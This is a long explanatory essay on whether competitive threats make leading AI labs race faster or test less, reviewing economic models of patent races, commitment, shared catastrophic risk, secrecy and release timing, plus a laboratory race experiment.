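In the worked example, the leader's position is worth 138 without a challenger. If W stays at 200, the threat speeds the leader up when L is below 138 and slows it down when L is above 138. If the leader can copy a challenger's technology so quickly and cheaply that it still earns 160, leaving the challenger 40, it has some reason to let the challenger develop the technology, and its own success rate falls from 0.124 to 0.113.

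The fall is small because the challenger, which also expects the leader to copy it, does little research (its rate is 0.07). Together, the two firms still make the discovery sooner than the leader would alone, so a threat can speed up the industry even when it slows the leader.

Copying in both directions has a much larger effect on the leader. Suppose either firm can copy the other, and the winner gets 110 of the 200 while the copier gets 90. The leader's success rate falls to 0.03, a quarter of what it would choose without a challenger. Losing still leaves the leader slightly worse off than it is now, so L is below V. But the rule about L and V is no longer enough to determine how the leader responds, because copying has also cut the value of winning from 200 to 110.

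When copying is cheaper than inventing, each firm may wait for the other to go first. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, found that two firms considering a growing market either race to preempt each other or wait each other out in a "war of attrition". Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain.

Compensation can also remove the leader's reason to respond. In Parra's model, a challenger whose invention infringes the leader's patent must pay the leader for its lost profits. If courts always enforced this, L would equal V, and the leader would have no extra reason to hurry. Parra shows that strong enough protection makes challengers invest less than the leader throughout the life of the patent, but the leader's higher investment would not be a response to them. AI labs have no comparable protection, because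 a lab that takes the lead doesn't have to compensate the one it passes.

AI labs can copy one another by reading rivals' publications, hiring their staff, or training a model on the answers of a better one (distillation). Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are within a few months of one another suggests that a new capability doesn't stay exclusive for long, although rivals that reach it soon afterwards may have already been working on it rather than copying it.

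However, copying seems to be incomplete. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the performance frontier has become more crowded, but that developers differ persistently in what their models are relatively good at. A lab that wants to match a rival's model also has to train its own, at great expense, and may lose customers in the meantime.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the extreme case where every lab publishes its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Part of the slowdown comes from the danger, because each lab's research would advance every lab's models, and each lab would therefore bear all the extra risk to the industry that its own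 research creates. Gan adds that real open releases fall short of this ideal, because they come late and labs keep some research private.

The leading AI labs probably have more to lose from a challenger's success than to gain from copying it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that rivals take most of the share an old version loses supports this. The most likely exception is a company like Google, which can offer a copied model to the users of its many other products and may keep most of them even if it is a few months late. But fast copying shrinks the prize, so it could cancel much of the threat's effect even where no leader would welcome losing.

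### A leader that commits first

In the models so far, both firms choose their research spending at the same time. In *Innovation by Leaders* (2004), Etro asked what changes if the leader can commit to its spending first and the challengers then respond. The answer depends on how many challengers can enter.

Suppose each firm pays a one-off 20 to join the race, on top of its yearly research spending. This fee does not change the success rates in the original example of a drastic innovation. Under free entry, challengers join until the next one could only break even.

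| Situation | Leader's success rate | Each challenger's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No challenger | 0.12 | – |
| One challenger, simultaneous choice | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| One challenger, leader commits first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Free entry, simultaneous choice | 0 | 0.36 |
| Free entry, leader commits first | 0.40 | 0.36 |

With a single challenger, committing first makes the leader do slightly less research. Each firm does more research when the other does more, so the leader holds back so that the challenger does too, which lets the leader keep its current profit for longer. Its research rate is still nearly double what it would be without a challenger.

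With free entry and no commitment, the threat of entry stops the leader's research completely. In this example, about five challengers join the race. One more outsider would roughly break even by joining, but the leader would do worse than an outsider because its own success would end its current income. Etro thought this described real markets poorly, since leaders do a lot of research and often stay in front for several rounds.

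The result reverses if the leader can commit to a level of research before challengers decide whether to enter. When the leader does more research, fewer challengers enter, and the industry's total success rate stays the same. The leader's current profit therefore lasts equally long on average however much research it does. Holding back would not protect that profit, so the replacement effect disappears. In the example, the leader chooses a research level of 0.40, higher than that of any of the roughly four challengers that still enter.

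By the same logic, a leader that slowed down under free entry would not delay the technology, because new challengers would take its place. AI companies make a similar argument when they say they can't slow down alone. But the argument holds only if outsiders can afford to join the race, and Epoch AI counts only five labs at the frontier of computing power, which suggests that few can.

Kiedaisch (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights in a Quality-Ladder Model with Persistent Leadership*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In his main model, research becomes more expensive for everyone as the industry does more of it. A leader that moves first can then make entry unprofitable by doing a lot of research, and it does more when challengers have more to gain from entering. Kiedaisch points out that this can't happen in Reinganum's models, where a firm's research costs rise only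 with its own effort. The leading AI labs compete for a limited supply of chips and experienced researchers, so each probably raises the others' costs.

But in a version of Kiedaisch's model where challengers must first pay to catch up with the latest technology, leaders can deter entry without doing any research. Secrecy about training methods might let leading AI labs do the same if it left outsiders too far behind to try.

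Etro gives investing in laboratories and hiring researchers as examples of commitments. An AI lab's contract for several years of computing power looks similar if the lab can't easily cancel it and its rivals know about it. Once the lab has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, an extra experiment costs it little, so it has reason to do more research than it otherwise would.

However, a lab can use the same chips to serve customers, improve capabilities or do safety research, as Gan's model assumes. A contract therefore commits the lab to paying for computing power, but only loosely to a particular pace of capabilities work. Its rivals are also buying computing power, often at about the same time, so it is hard to say that any of them moved first. And because so few firms can enter at the frontier, the rows with one challenger are probably a better guide to AI than those with free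 entry. With one challenger, committing first would make a leader slightly less aggressive, so a large computing contract is not by itself a sign that a lab is racing to keep challengers out.

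## How the size of the lead changes the answer

In Reinganum's models, past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of success, so no firm can get ahead during a race. AI labs can build up leads, and a lab may respond differently to a challenger when it is a year ahead than when it is a month ahead. Models in which past research does improve a firm's chances give some idea of how close a challenger must be to affect the leader's pace.

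### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race between two firms whose chances of success rise with experience. Both firms work at the same fixed intensity, and each can see the other's progress. The prize is large enough to cover the cost of one firm's research but not two. If one firm starts even a day before the other, the later one gives up immediately.

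The follower gives up because it can foresee that it would have to quit later, so it has no reason to spend money in the meantime. If both firms carried on, the one with more experience would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. Had the follower stayed in, it might still have made the discovery first by luck, but it could never have become the favourite.

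The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can *leapfrog*, which means passing the leader in one step instead of first drawing level. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into a preliminary invention and the development of a product. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first takes the lead, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower might give up at once, try for a limited time, or keep going. In AI, a new training method could have the same effect as the preliminary invention if it made experience with the old method less valuable.

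In their last model, firms can also choose how fast to work. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A leader with no challenger would always take one step, because that is cheaper per step. Each firm learns of its rival's move only after the period ends.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, two steps in the same period cost 3, and the leader is three steps from the end.

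| Challenger's position | Leader's average steps per period | What the challenger does |
|---|---|---|
| No challenger | 1 | – |
| Two or more steps behind | 1 | Quits |
| One step behind | 1.57 | Quits 8 times in 9, otherwise takes two steps |
| Level | 2 | Takes two steps |

A level challenger doubles the leader's pace, and a challenger two steps behind has no effect on it. When the challenger is one step behind, it nearly always quits, but the leader still takes two steps 57% of the time. The leader has to choose its pace before it knows whether the challenger has quit, and a challenger that could count on a slow leader would stay and catch up. If the prize were worth 40, the leader would take two steps 82% of the time.

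In this model, how far ahead the leader must be before it can relax depends on how quickly it learns what its challenger is doing. Secrecy slows that learning, so the leader needs a larger lead. If the firms learned of each other's moves twice as fast, a challenger more than half a step behind would quit. With no delay, any lead would be enough to make the challenger quit.

These results assume that the race can't be profitable for two firms. If it could, the follower would have no reason to quit. Several AI labs earn revenue at the same time, and a lab that falls behind can stay in the race and narrow the gap with a later model, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. But the leader hurries because the challenger might close the gap before the leader can respond, and that reason applies quite well to AI. Pre-training a model takes weeks or months, so an AI lab needs a lead at least that long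 before it can safely wait and see.

### Whether effort peaks when rivals are level

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied races in which luck matters and each firm responds to the other's progress. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

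The change in the leader's effort as the gap narrows is better evidence that the follower influences it than the leader's working harder than the follower, because the leader is the same firm throughout and only the follower's relative position has changed. The difference in effort between the two firms doesn't show that the follower is the cause.

By contrast, Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that when two firms keep innovating with no finish line, competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to outstrip its rival and make its lead last, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to keep its rival from securing a lasting one.

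In Hörner's model, the leader responds to its challenger even when the challenger looks too far behind to matter. Someone who judged the threat only by the size of the gap would wrongly conclude that the leader was hurrying for its own reasons. Because AI has no agreed finish line, the possibility that a leading lab is behaving the same way deserves to be taken seriously.

Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, also found that a leader's effort can rise with its lead, because it wants to avoid future competition. But that result assumes research leaves no lasting know-how. When firms learn by doing research, leaders tend to "rest on their laurels". AI labs do carry know-how from one model to the next, but Zhang and colleagues found that it loses value quickly. A leading lab could therefore relax only for a short time.

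Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers to play simplified races:

- Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers' model and found only limited support for it. The gap between players mostly did not affect investment as the theory predicted, and leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close.
- *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, which reports an experiment where players could also benefit from each other's research, found the most effort among players who were tied. Leaders came next and followers last.
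- Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, had volunteers play races without an end. Investment was highest when rivals were close, and in most versions of the game one player eventually became an entrenched leader.

On balance, the experiments suggest that a leader works harder when its challenger is close than when it is distant, even in a race with no end. The leading AI labs are usually months apart, so they are probably in the range where a challenger has a large effect. It is less certain whether a longer lead would reduce the leader's effort, because Hörner's reason for continuing to work hard would then apply.

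### Spending a lead on caution

People who worry about AI safety sometimes hope that a responsible lab will get well ahead and then use its lead to be careful. A lab that is four months ahead of its challenger could spend three months on extra testing and still release first. On this view, a longer lead makes the leader safer, and anything that helps challengers catch up is dangerous.

This works only if the lead is real. Anthropic and OpenAI each led on a different test in November 2026, so each could have believed it had a lead it could use up. A gap of a few points on a test also doesn't measure how many months ahead the leader is. Over the next three months, the leader will compete with the model its challenger is about to release, rather than the one already on sale.

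The leader also has to know how long its lead is. It can test its rivals' public models but not the ones still in development. If it is four months ahead but can be confident of only one month, it can use only that month. In Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis, the leader hurries for a similar reason, even though its challenger has usually already quit.

The leading lab must also expect its lead to last while it is being careful. *pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that real development is more chaotic than talk of "lead time" implies, and that laggards who are not far behind could, with some luck, catch up. Leapfrogging makes the lead even less secure, because a challenger that finds a better method doesn't have to repeat the leader's last four months of work before overtaking it.

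How long the lead lasts depends on whether the leader delays its releases or pauses its research. Suppose it is four months ahead. If it delays every release by three months for testing but continues its research, it can keep releasing one month before its challenger indefinitely. If it instead stops research for three months with every generation, its lead shrinks to one month after the first stop, and it falls behind after the second. Anthropic's six-week pause in pre-training was closer to stopping research, whereas longer testing would mainly have delayed its sales.

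Finally, the leader has to prefer caution to the other things it could do with the time. In the earlier example, where a rival could copy the technology after three months, the leader gives up a head start worth 20 if it spends those months on testing. It could also use its lead to get further ahead, as Hörner's leader does, so a lab might never consider its lead long enough to use for testing.

The argument is therefore strongest for a lab with a long and secure lead that it can measure. OpenAI was probably the last lab to have anything close to such a lead, in the year after it released GPT-4. A lead of a few weeks would be long enough for some additional testing, but not for repeated pauses in research.

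### When both labs share the danger

A leader might also slow down if it expects the challenger to slow down too, even if it doesn't expect to keep its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The *safety threshold* is how much capability the world can handle, given the state of alignment research and of its institutions. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed and isn't affected by anything they do.

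A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance of this disaster per unit of time. It can jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the firm moves further above it. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

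Until a disaster happens, a firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, what a firm does depends on its position:

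- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If it is exactly at the threshold, it can move forward at speed g.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then follow it together at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they both pause. If they are too far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

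#### Three levels of risk

The results are easiest to follow if the hazard, h, is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if they race together than if they pace together, but racing exposes them to h. If h is lower than (1 − g)(α − β), both would rather race together than pace together.

Now suppose the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids h for as long as it stays ahead. It will therefore race if h is below (1 − g)α. This limit is higher than the first one because the rival does not slow down in return.

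Between these two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), which put the limits at 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are per unit of current profit, for firms that start level at the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibrium |
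|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying one does. The limits stay the same.

In one of their examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader's better choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader races, it gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit. Slowing down gets it 0.340 if the follower races on after catching up, and 0.370 if the follower also slows down then.

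In the last case, the leader gives up its entire lead and still ends up better off, but only if the challenger stops racing when it draws level. The lead doesn't have to last, although the earlier argument for using a lead to be more cautious assumed that it did.

Pacing becomes easier to sustain if safety research moves faster. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits in the table would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms gain little from racing when the safe speed is nearly as fast as the racing speed. More patient firms are also more willing to pace when the hazard increases with distance, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

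#### Whether the challenger causes the racing

Fudenberg and Koh's model is less informative about whether a challenger speeds up the leader. If the hazard h is constant, a firm with no rival would race whenever h is below (1 − g)α. The same limit applies to a leader whose rival always races. In the table, a lone firm would race at a hazard of 0.7, but two firms might pace.

The result doesn't show that challengers make AI safer, because it follows from a profit formula in which extra capability raises a firm's profit by the same percentage with or without a rival. That formula excludes the replacement effect, so it can't show the threat of entry weakening that effect.

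*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which extra capability can be worth proportionally more to a firm with a stronger rival. Firms in this model can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not without limit. A challenger can therefore make the outcome more dangerous, though how much more depends on how strongly the challenger's progress raises the value of the leader's own.

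Both models have only two firms, while AI has several frontier labs, and a third lab that kept racing could undo an understanding between the first two. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that the firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a leader could slow down at what it believes is the threshold while a challenger that sincerely thinks the threshold is further off keeps going. The result that pacing is possible seems more useful than any of the limits.

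### When rivals can't see each other's progress

A lab usually has more capable models internally than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed.

The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race when the other does. But if a firm starts racing secretly and its rival finds out only after a lag of L, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L in the meantime. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races for ever, so a long enough lag makes cheating worthwhile.

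With the values used above and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than about 0.20 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the lag must be shorter than about 0.61 units. The unit is arbitrary, so neither figure translates into months. Pacing cannot last with any lag if the hazard is below its lower limit, but it can last with any lag if the hazard is at or above its upper limit.

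Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow it. They may understate the case for disclosure, because hidden capabilities in their model are harmless until deployment. In practice, a lab can use a powerful internal AI system to speed up its own research, and that system can be dangerous before it is released.

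In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster detection can make it harder for both firms to stop at once, because each loses little by waiting for confirmation. When detection is fast enough, this problem goes away, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow almost immediately. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until there is a disaster.

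The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. So a lab that convinces its challengers it will always race may make them race too, even if the lab would secretly prefer to stop.

Secrecy is a concern in both the 1983 and 2026 models, but for different reasons. In the 1983 model, the leader hurries because a challenger might be catching up unseen. In the 2026 model, each firm is tempted to break away because its rival won't notice in time. In both, the threat of entry depends partly on what labs disclose, as well as on how far apart they are.

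### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paid them to play a technological race in which speed was risky. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe development 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

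The winner's chance of ending up with nothing from the race was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum, the chance would be 30%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not. Overall, participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other groups, so the level of risk may have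 had some effect.

The researchers then did an exploratory analysis, which they had not planned before seeing the data, of how choices changed during the race. Their main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The table shows changes in log-odds, and a positive number means that Unsafe choices were more likely.

| Regression | Each step further ahead | Rival chose Unsafe in the last round |
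|---|---|---|
| Effects simply added together | 0.106 (p < 0.1) | 0.863 (p < 0.001) |
| Effects allowed to depend on each other | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) |
| The same, with the player's first choice included | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Preregistered type of model | −0.286 (p = 0.064) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |

The response to a rival's Unsafe choice is the more convincing finding. The effect is positive in every version, and in the third row a rival's Unsafe choice raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by more than 80%. In the preregistered type of model, the effect is smaller and just misses the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05).

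The evidence that being ahead made people more careful is much weaker. In the third row, each extra step of lead reduces the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the result is only just significant, and without the player's first choice it isn't significant. The negative estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate in the third row is positive, about 0.17.

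The confusion may be partly because players got ahead mainly by choosing Unsafe. Players inclined to choose it would take the lead and keep choosing it, which could hide a tendency for others to become more careful once they were ahead. Including the first choice only partly corrects for this.

The rules of the game may also explain why some leaders were careful. Only winners could suffer the setback, so choosing Unsafe was less of a risk for a player who was far behind than for a leader, who was likely to win the prize. A catastrophe from AI could hit every lab, so a real challenger might have more reason for caution than the losing players did.

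A laboratory game can show whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts, and it lets researchers change one incentive at a time, which is nearly impossible with real companies. But it can't show how strongly a company would respond. The participants were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about twenty minutes, whereas an AI lab has a board and investors, and its reputation and billions of dollars are at stake.

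This game also can't show whether having a challenger makes a leader take more risks, because every participant had one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition the same throughout and changed only the maximum risk. A version in which some people developed the technology alone, for the same prize and with the same risk of losing it, would come much closer to answering the question.

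## When going faster means testing less

The rules of Fernández Domingos and Han's game always made the faster choice the unsafe one. A real lab can instead go faster by spending more on research, and still test each model for as long as before. A leader threatened by entry will cut testing time only if testing delays the release and spending more money can't shorten the delay.

### When money can't buy the time back

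Suppose a lab has finished training a model and plans eight weeks of tests before releasing it. It could have done three weeks of that work earlier, on unfinished versions, and it can save another two by paying for more testers. To save the remaining three weeks, it has to test less. Some of the remaining tests need the final model, because late adjustments can change how it behaves. Others have to follow one another, as when testers find a flaw, developers fix it, and testers check that the fix worked and caused no new problem.

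The lab gains from saving them only if the delay costs it something. Say the model would add $100 million a week to profits. Three weeks of testing then postpone $300 million, which the lab may mostly recover later if it has no challenger. If a challenger is about to release a similar model, the lab could also lose customers who never return. A few dozen extra testers cost very little by comparison, so a sensible lab speeds up its tests with money first and drops tests last. (These figures are invented.)

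Threats are also most likely to reduce testing time when the leading lab learns of them late. With a year's warning of a challenger, the lab can put more into research. With only a month's warning of a rival's release, it has already done its research, and most of the work left before it can release its own model is testing.

Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. How much testing a lab gives up should depend on how much share it would lose, how dangerous the model might be, and who pays for the damage.

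### An early model of the trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

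If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would leave it no better off than letting the leader win. A leader with no challenger would choose full safety, so in this model the leader cuts safety only because of the threat.

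Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, and that the teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team in that position can't tell whether skimping on safety would change whether it wins.

But the teams in the model can't spend more money or hire more people. They can only go faster by giving up safety, so we can't use the model to explain when a lab would choose that over other ways to speed up.

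### A sole developer's choice

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start from the timing of a release. A lab has a finished model and two periods in which to sell it. It can release the model at once, or spend the first period testing and then decide. Four numbers determine which is better:

- λ is the probability that the model is unsafe.
- L is the lab's liability, meaning what it pays if it releases an unsafe model.
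- β is the accuracy of the test, meaning the share of unsafe models it catches. (It never flags a safe one.)
- δ is the weight of the second period's profits relative to the first's.

A safe model earns the lab 1 in each period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period when the lab releases it, and the lab then withdraws it. The expected profits of a lab with no rival are:

Release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

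Test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, liability is 10 and the two periods count equally. (If a period lasted three months, a liability of 10 would be two and a half years' profit.) Releasing now is worth 1.8 in expected profit minus 1 in expected liability, or 0.8. With a perfect test, testing first is worth 0.9, so the lab tests.

The difference of 0.1 is the expected loss in the first period, when the lab would earn 0.9 on average and pay 1. The second period is worth 0.9 either way, because by then the lab knows whether its model is safe.

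If liability were below 9, the first period would be profitable on average, and the lab would release immediately even if a perfect test were available. A lab can therefore rush a release even when no challenger threatens to enter.

A less accurate test also makes the lab release sooner. If the test catches fewer than 90% of unsafe models, the lab prefers to release immediately, because testing would postpone many catastrophes without preventing them. If the test catches fewer than half, the lab never uses it. It abandons the model if liability is above 18 and otherwise releases it immediately.

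This result depends on the lab being able to withdraw an unsafe model before it does more harm. If the harm continued in the second period, releasing now would be worth −0.2. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it, so the argument for learning by releasing is much weaker for such models.

Real tests are far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense. They also cite a study of models adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Perfect testing is still the best case to start with, because a sole developer then has no reason to hurry, so any haste after a rival enters must come from the rival.

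### Adding a rival that has not yet released

Now give a second lab a finished model of its own, also unreleased. It has no customers yet, so it is purely a threat. Choi and colleagues assume that the two labs are identical and that their risks are correlated, since AI developers use similar methods. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both models are safe is

(1 − λ)² + 0.5 × λ(1 − λ) = 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855.

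Each lab has a 4.5% chance of being the only one with a safe model, and there is a 5.5% chance that neither model is safe.

While only one lab is selling, it earns what a sole developer would. Labs that release in the same period split the market equally. If one lab releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the other releases. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which k exceeds one half.

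If its rival is going to test, a lab that releases early takes on the whole expected first-period loss of 0.1. In return it gets k of the second-period market instead of half, provided that both models are safe. (If only its own is safe, it will have the second period to itself whatever it did in the first.) Early release therefore pays if

δ × Pr(both safe) × (k − ½) > 0.1.

When k is 0.7, the left side is 0.855 × 0.2 = 0.171, and the lab releases early. When k is 0.6, the left side falls to 0.0855, and the lab tests.

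If its rival is going to release early, the lab has more reason to do the same. The two would split the first-period market, each taking half the profit and half the liability, so the lab's expected loss would be only 0.05. Releasing early still raises its second-period share by k − ½, this time from 1 − k to ½. Early release is now worthwhile if that gain is at least 0.0855.

The full payoffs are as follows.

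| One lab's expected profit | k = 0.6 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs test first | 0.4725 | 0.4725 |
| Both labs release early | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| It releases early, its rival tests | 0.4580 | 0.5435 |
| It tests, its rival releases early | 0.3870 | 0.3015 |

When k is 0.7, each lab does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip testing, and each earns 0.05 less than if both had tested. A sole developer with the same model and the same perfect test would have tested, so the threat of entry is the only reason the labs don't.

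With k at 0.6, a lab tests if it expects its rival to test and releases early if it expects its rival to release early. Both outcomes are equilibria, although both labs prefer the one with testing. Choi and colleagues describe the early-release equilibrium as driven by "fear of missing out". The two equilibria coexist when k is between about 0.56 and 0.62. Both labs test when k is below that range and release early when it is above.

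Talking would help the labs if k is 0.6. Neither would gain by breaking its word, so both can test if they trust each other's announcements. If k is 0.7, each would gain by breaking its word, so they would need a common rule that someone can enforce.

### How easily the rush disappears

The first-mover advantage in the example doesn't have to be large to prompt early release, but the expected loss is also small. If liability were 15, the first-period loss would be 0.6, and no value of k could make early release worthwhile against a rival that tests. Both labs might still release early for fear of missing out, but only if k were above about 0.85. In this model, the threat of entry mostly affects releases that a sole developer would have narrowly decided to delay.

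Fear of missing out also depends on the assumption that each lab's liability halves when both release. That is reasonable if harm rises with the number of customers, but less so if a single user could cause the catastrophe, since a lab with half the market might still face the full liability. If each lab's liability stayed at 10, both would test when k is 0.6. When k is 0.7, one would release early and the other would test, because the second lab would have an expected loss over the two periods if it also released early.

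The labs have a stronger incentive to rush when their models are more similar. If the models' risks are closely correlated, there is a higher chance that both are safe and that the labs compete in the second period, when the first-mover advantage matters. At a 10% risk the effect is small, with the k needed for an outright rush falling from 0.62 if the risks are independent to 0.61 if they are identical. At a 50% risk and a liability of 1.2, which gives the same expected loss of 0.1, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

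Price competition weakens the incentive to release early. Choi and colleagues consider an extension in which each customer brings in less profit while both labs are selling. In the example with k at 0.7, only one lab releases early if profit per customer falls by more than about 20%, and neither does if it falls by more than about 42%. In Gilbert and Newbery's bidding game, the prospect of a price war gave the leader more reason to win, because winning kept the challenger out. In Choi and colleagues' model, the challenger arrives anyway, so a price war only makes the early lab's extra customers less valuable.

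So much depends on how large k is in AI. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a substantial first-mover advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, which attracts more users. An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. And a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

That last advantage doesn't require a public release, so it gives a lab a reason to hurry a model past the tests that come before wide internal use, at a stage when outsiders are less likely to notice. The other two depend on having customers and on how hard it is for them to switch. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data helps less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning from more of it.

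The two labs in the model are also equals, and neither has a product on sale. A real leader still earns money from an older AI model while it tests the new one, so it loses less by waiting, as in the replacement effect, provided the challenger waits too. But if the challenger releases first, it may take customers from the old model as well, so an established leader could lose more by being late than either lab in the example.

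### When a lab waits for its rival to go first

A challenger can also make a lab release later. If two models are likely to share flaws, a lab can let its rival release first and see what goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, so one release shows whether both models are safe. They still have a 10% chance of being unsafe, but liability is 12 and k is only 0.55. The outcome depends on how good the tests are.

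| One lab's expected profit | Test catches 70% | Test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs test first | 0.144 | 0.234 |
| Both labs release early | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| It releases early, its rival waits | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| It waits, its rival releases early | 0.405 | 0.405 |

With the 70% test, one lab releases early and the other waits to learn from it. A sole developer would have released at once (0.60 against 0.54 for testing), so having a rival slows one of the two labs.

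With the 80% test, each lab waits whatever the other does. The labs would earn more in total if either or both released early (0.60 instead of about 0.47), but each would rather the other took the risk. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" compared with what the labs would do if they coordinated. A sole developer with the 80% test would also test first (earning 0.66 instead of 0.60), so the threat of entry doesn't cause the delay here.

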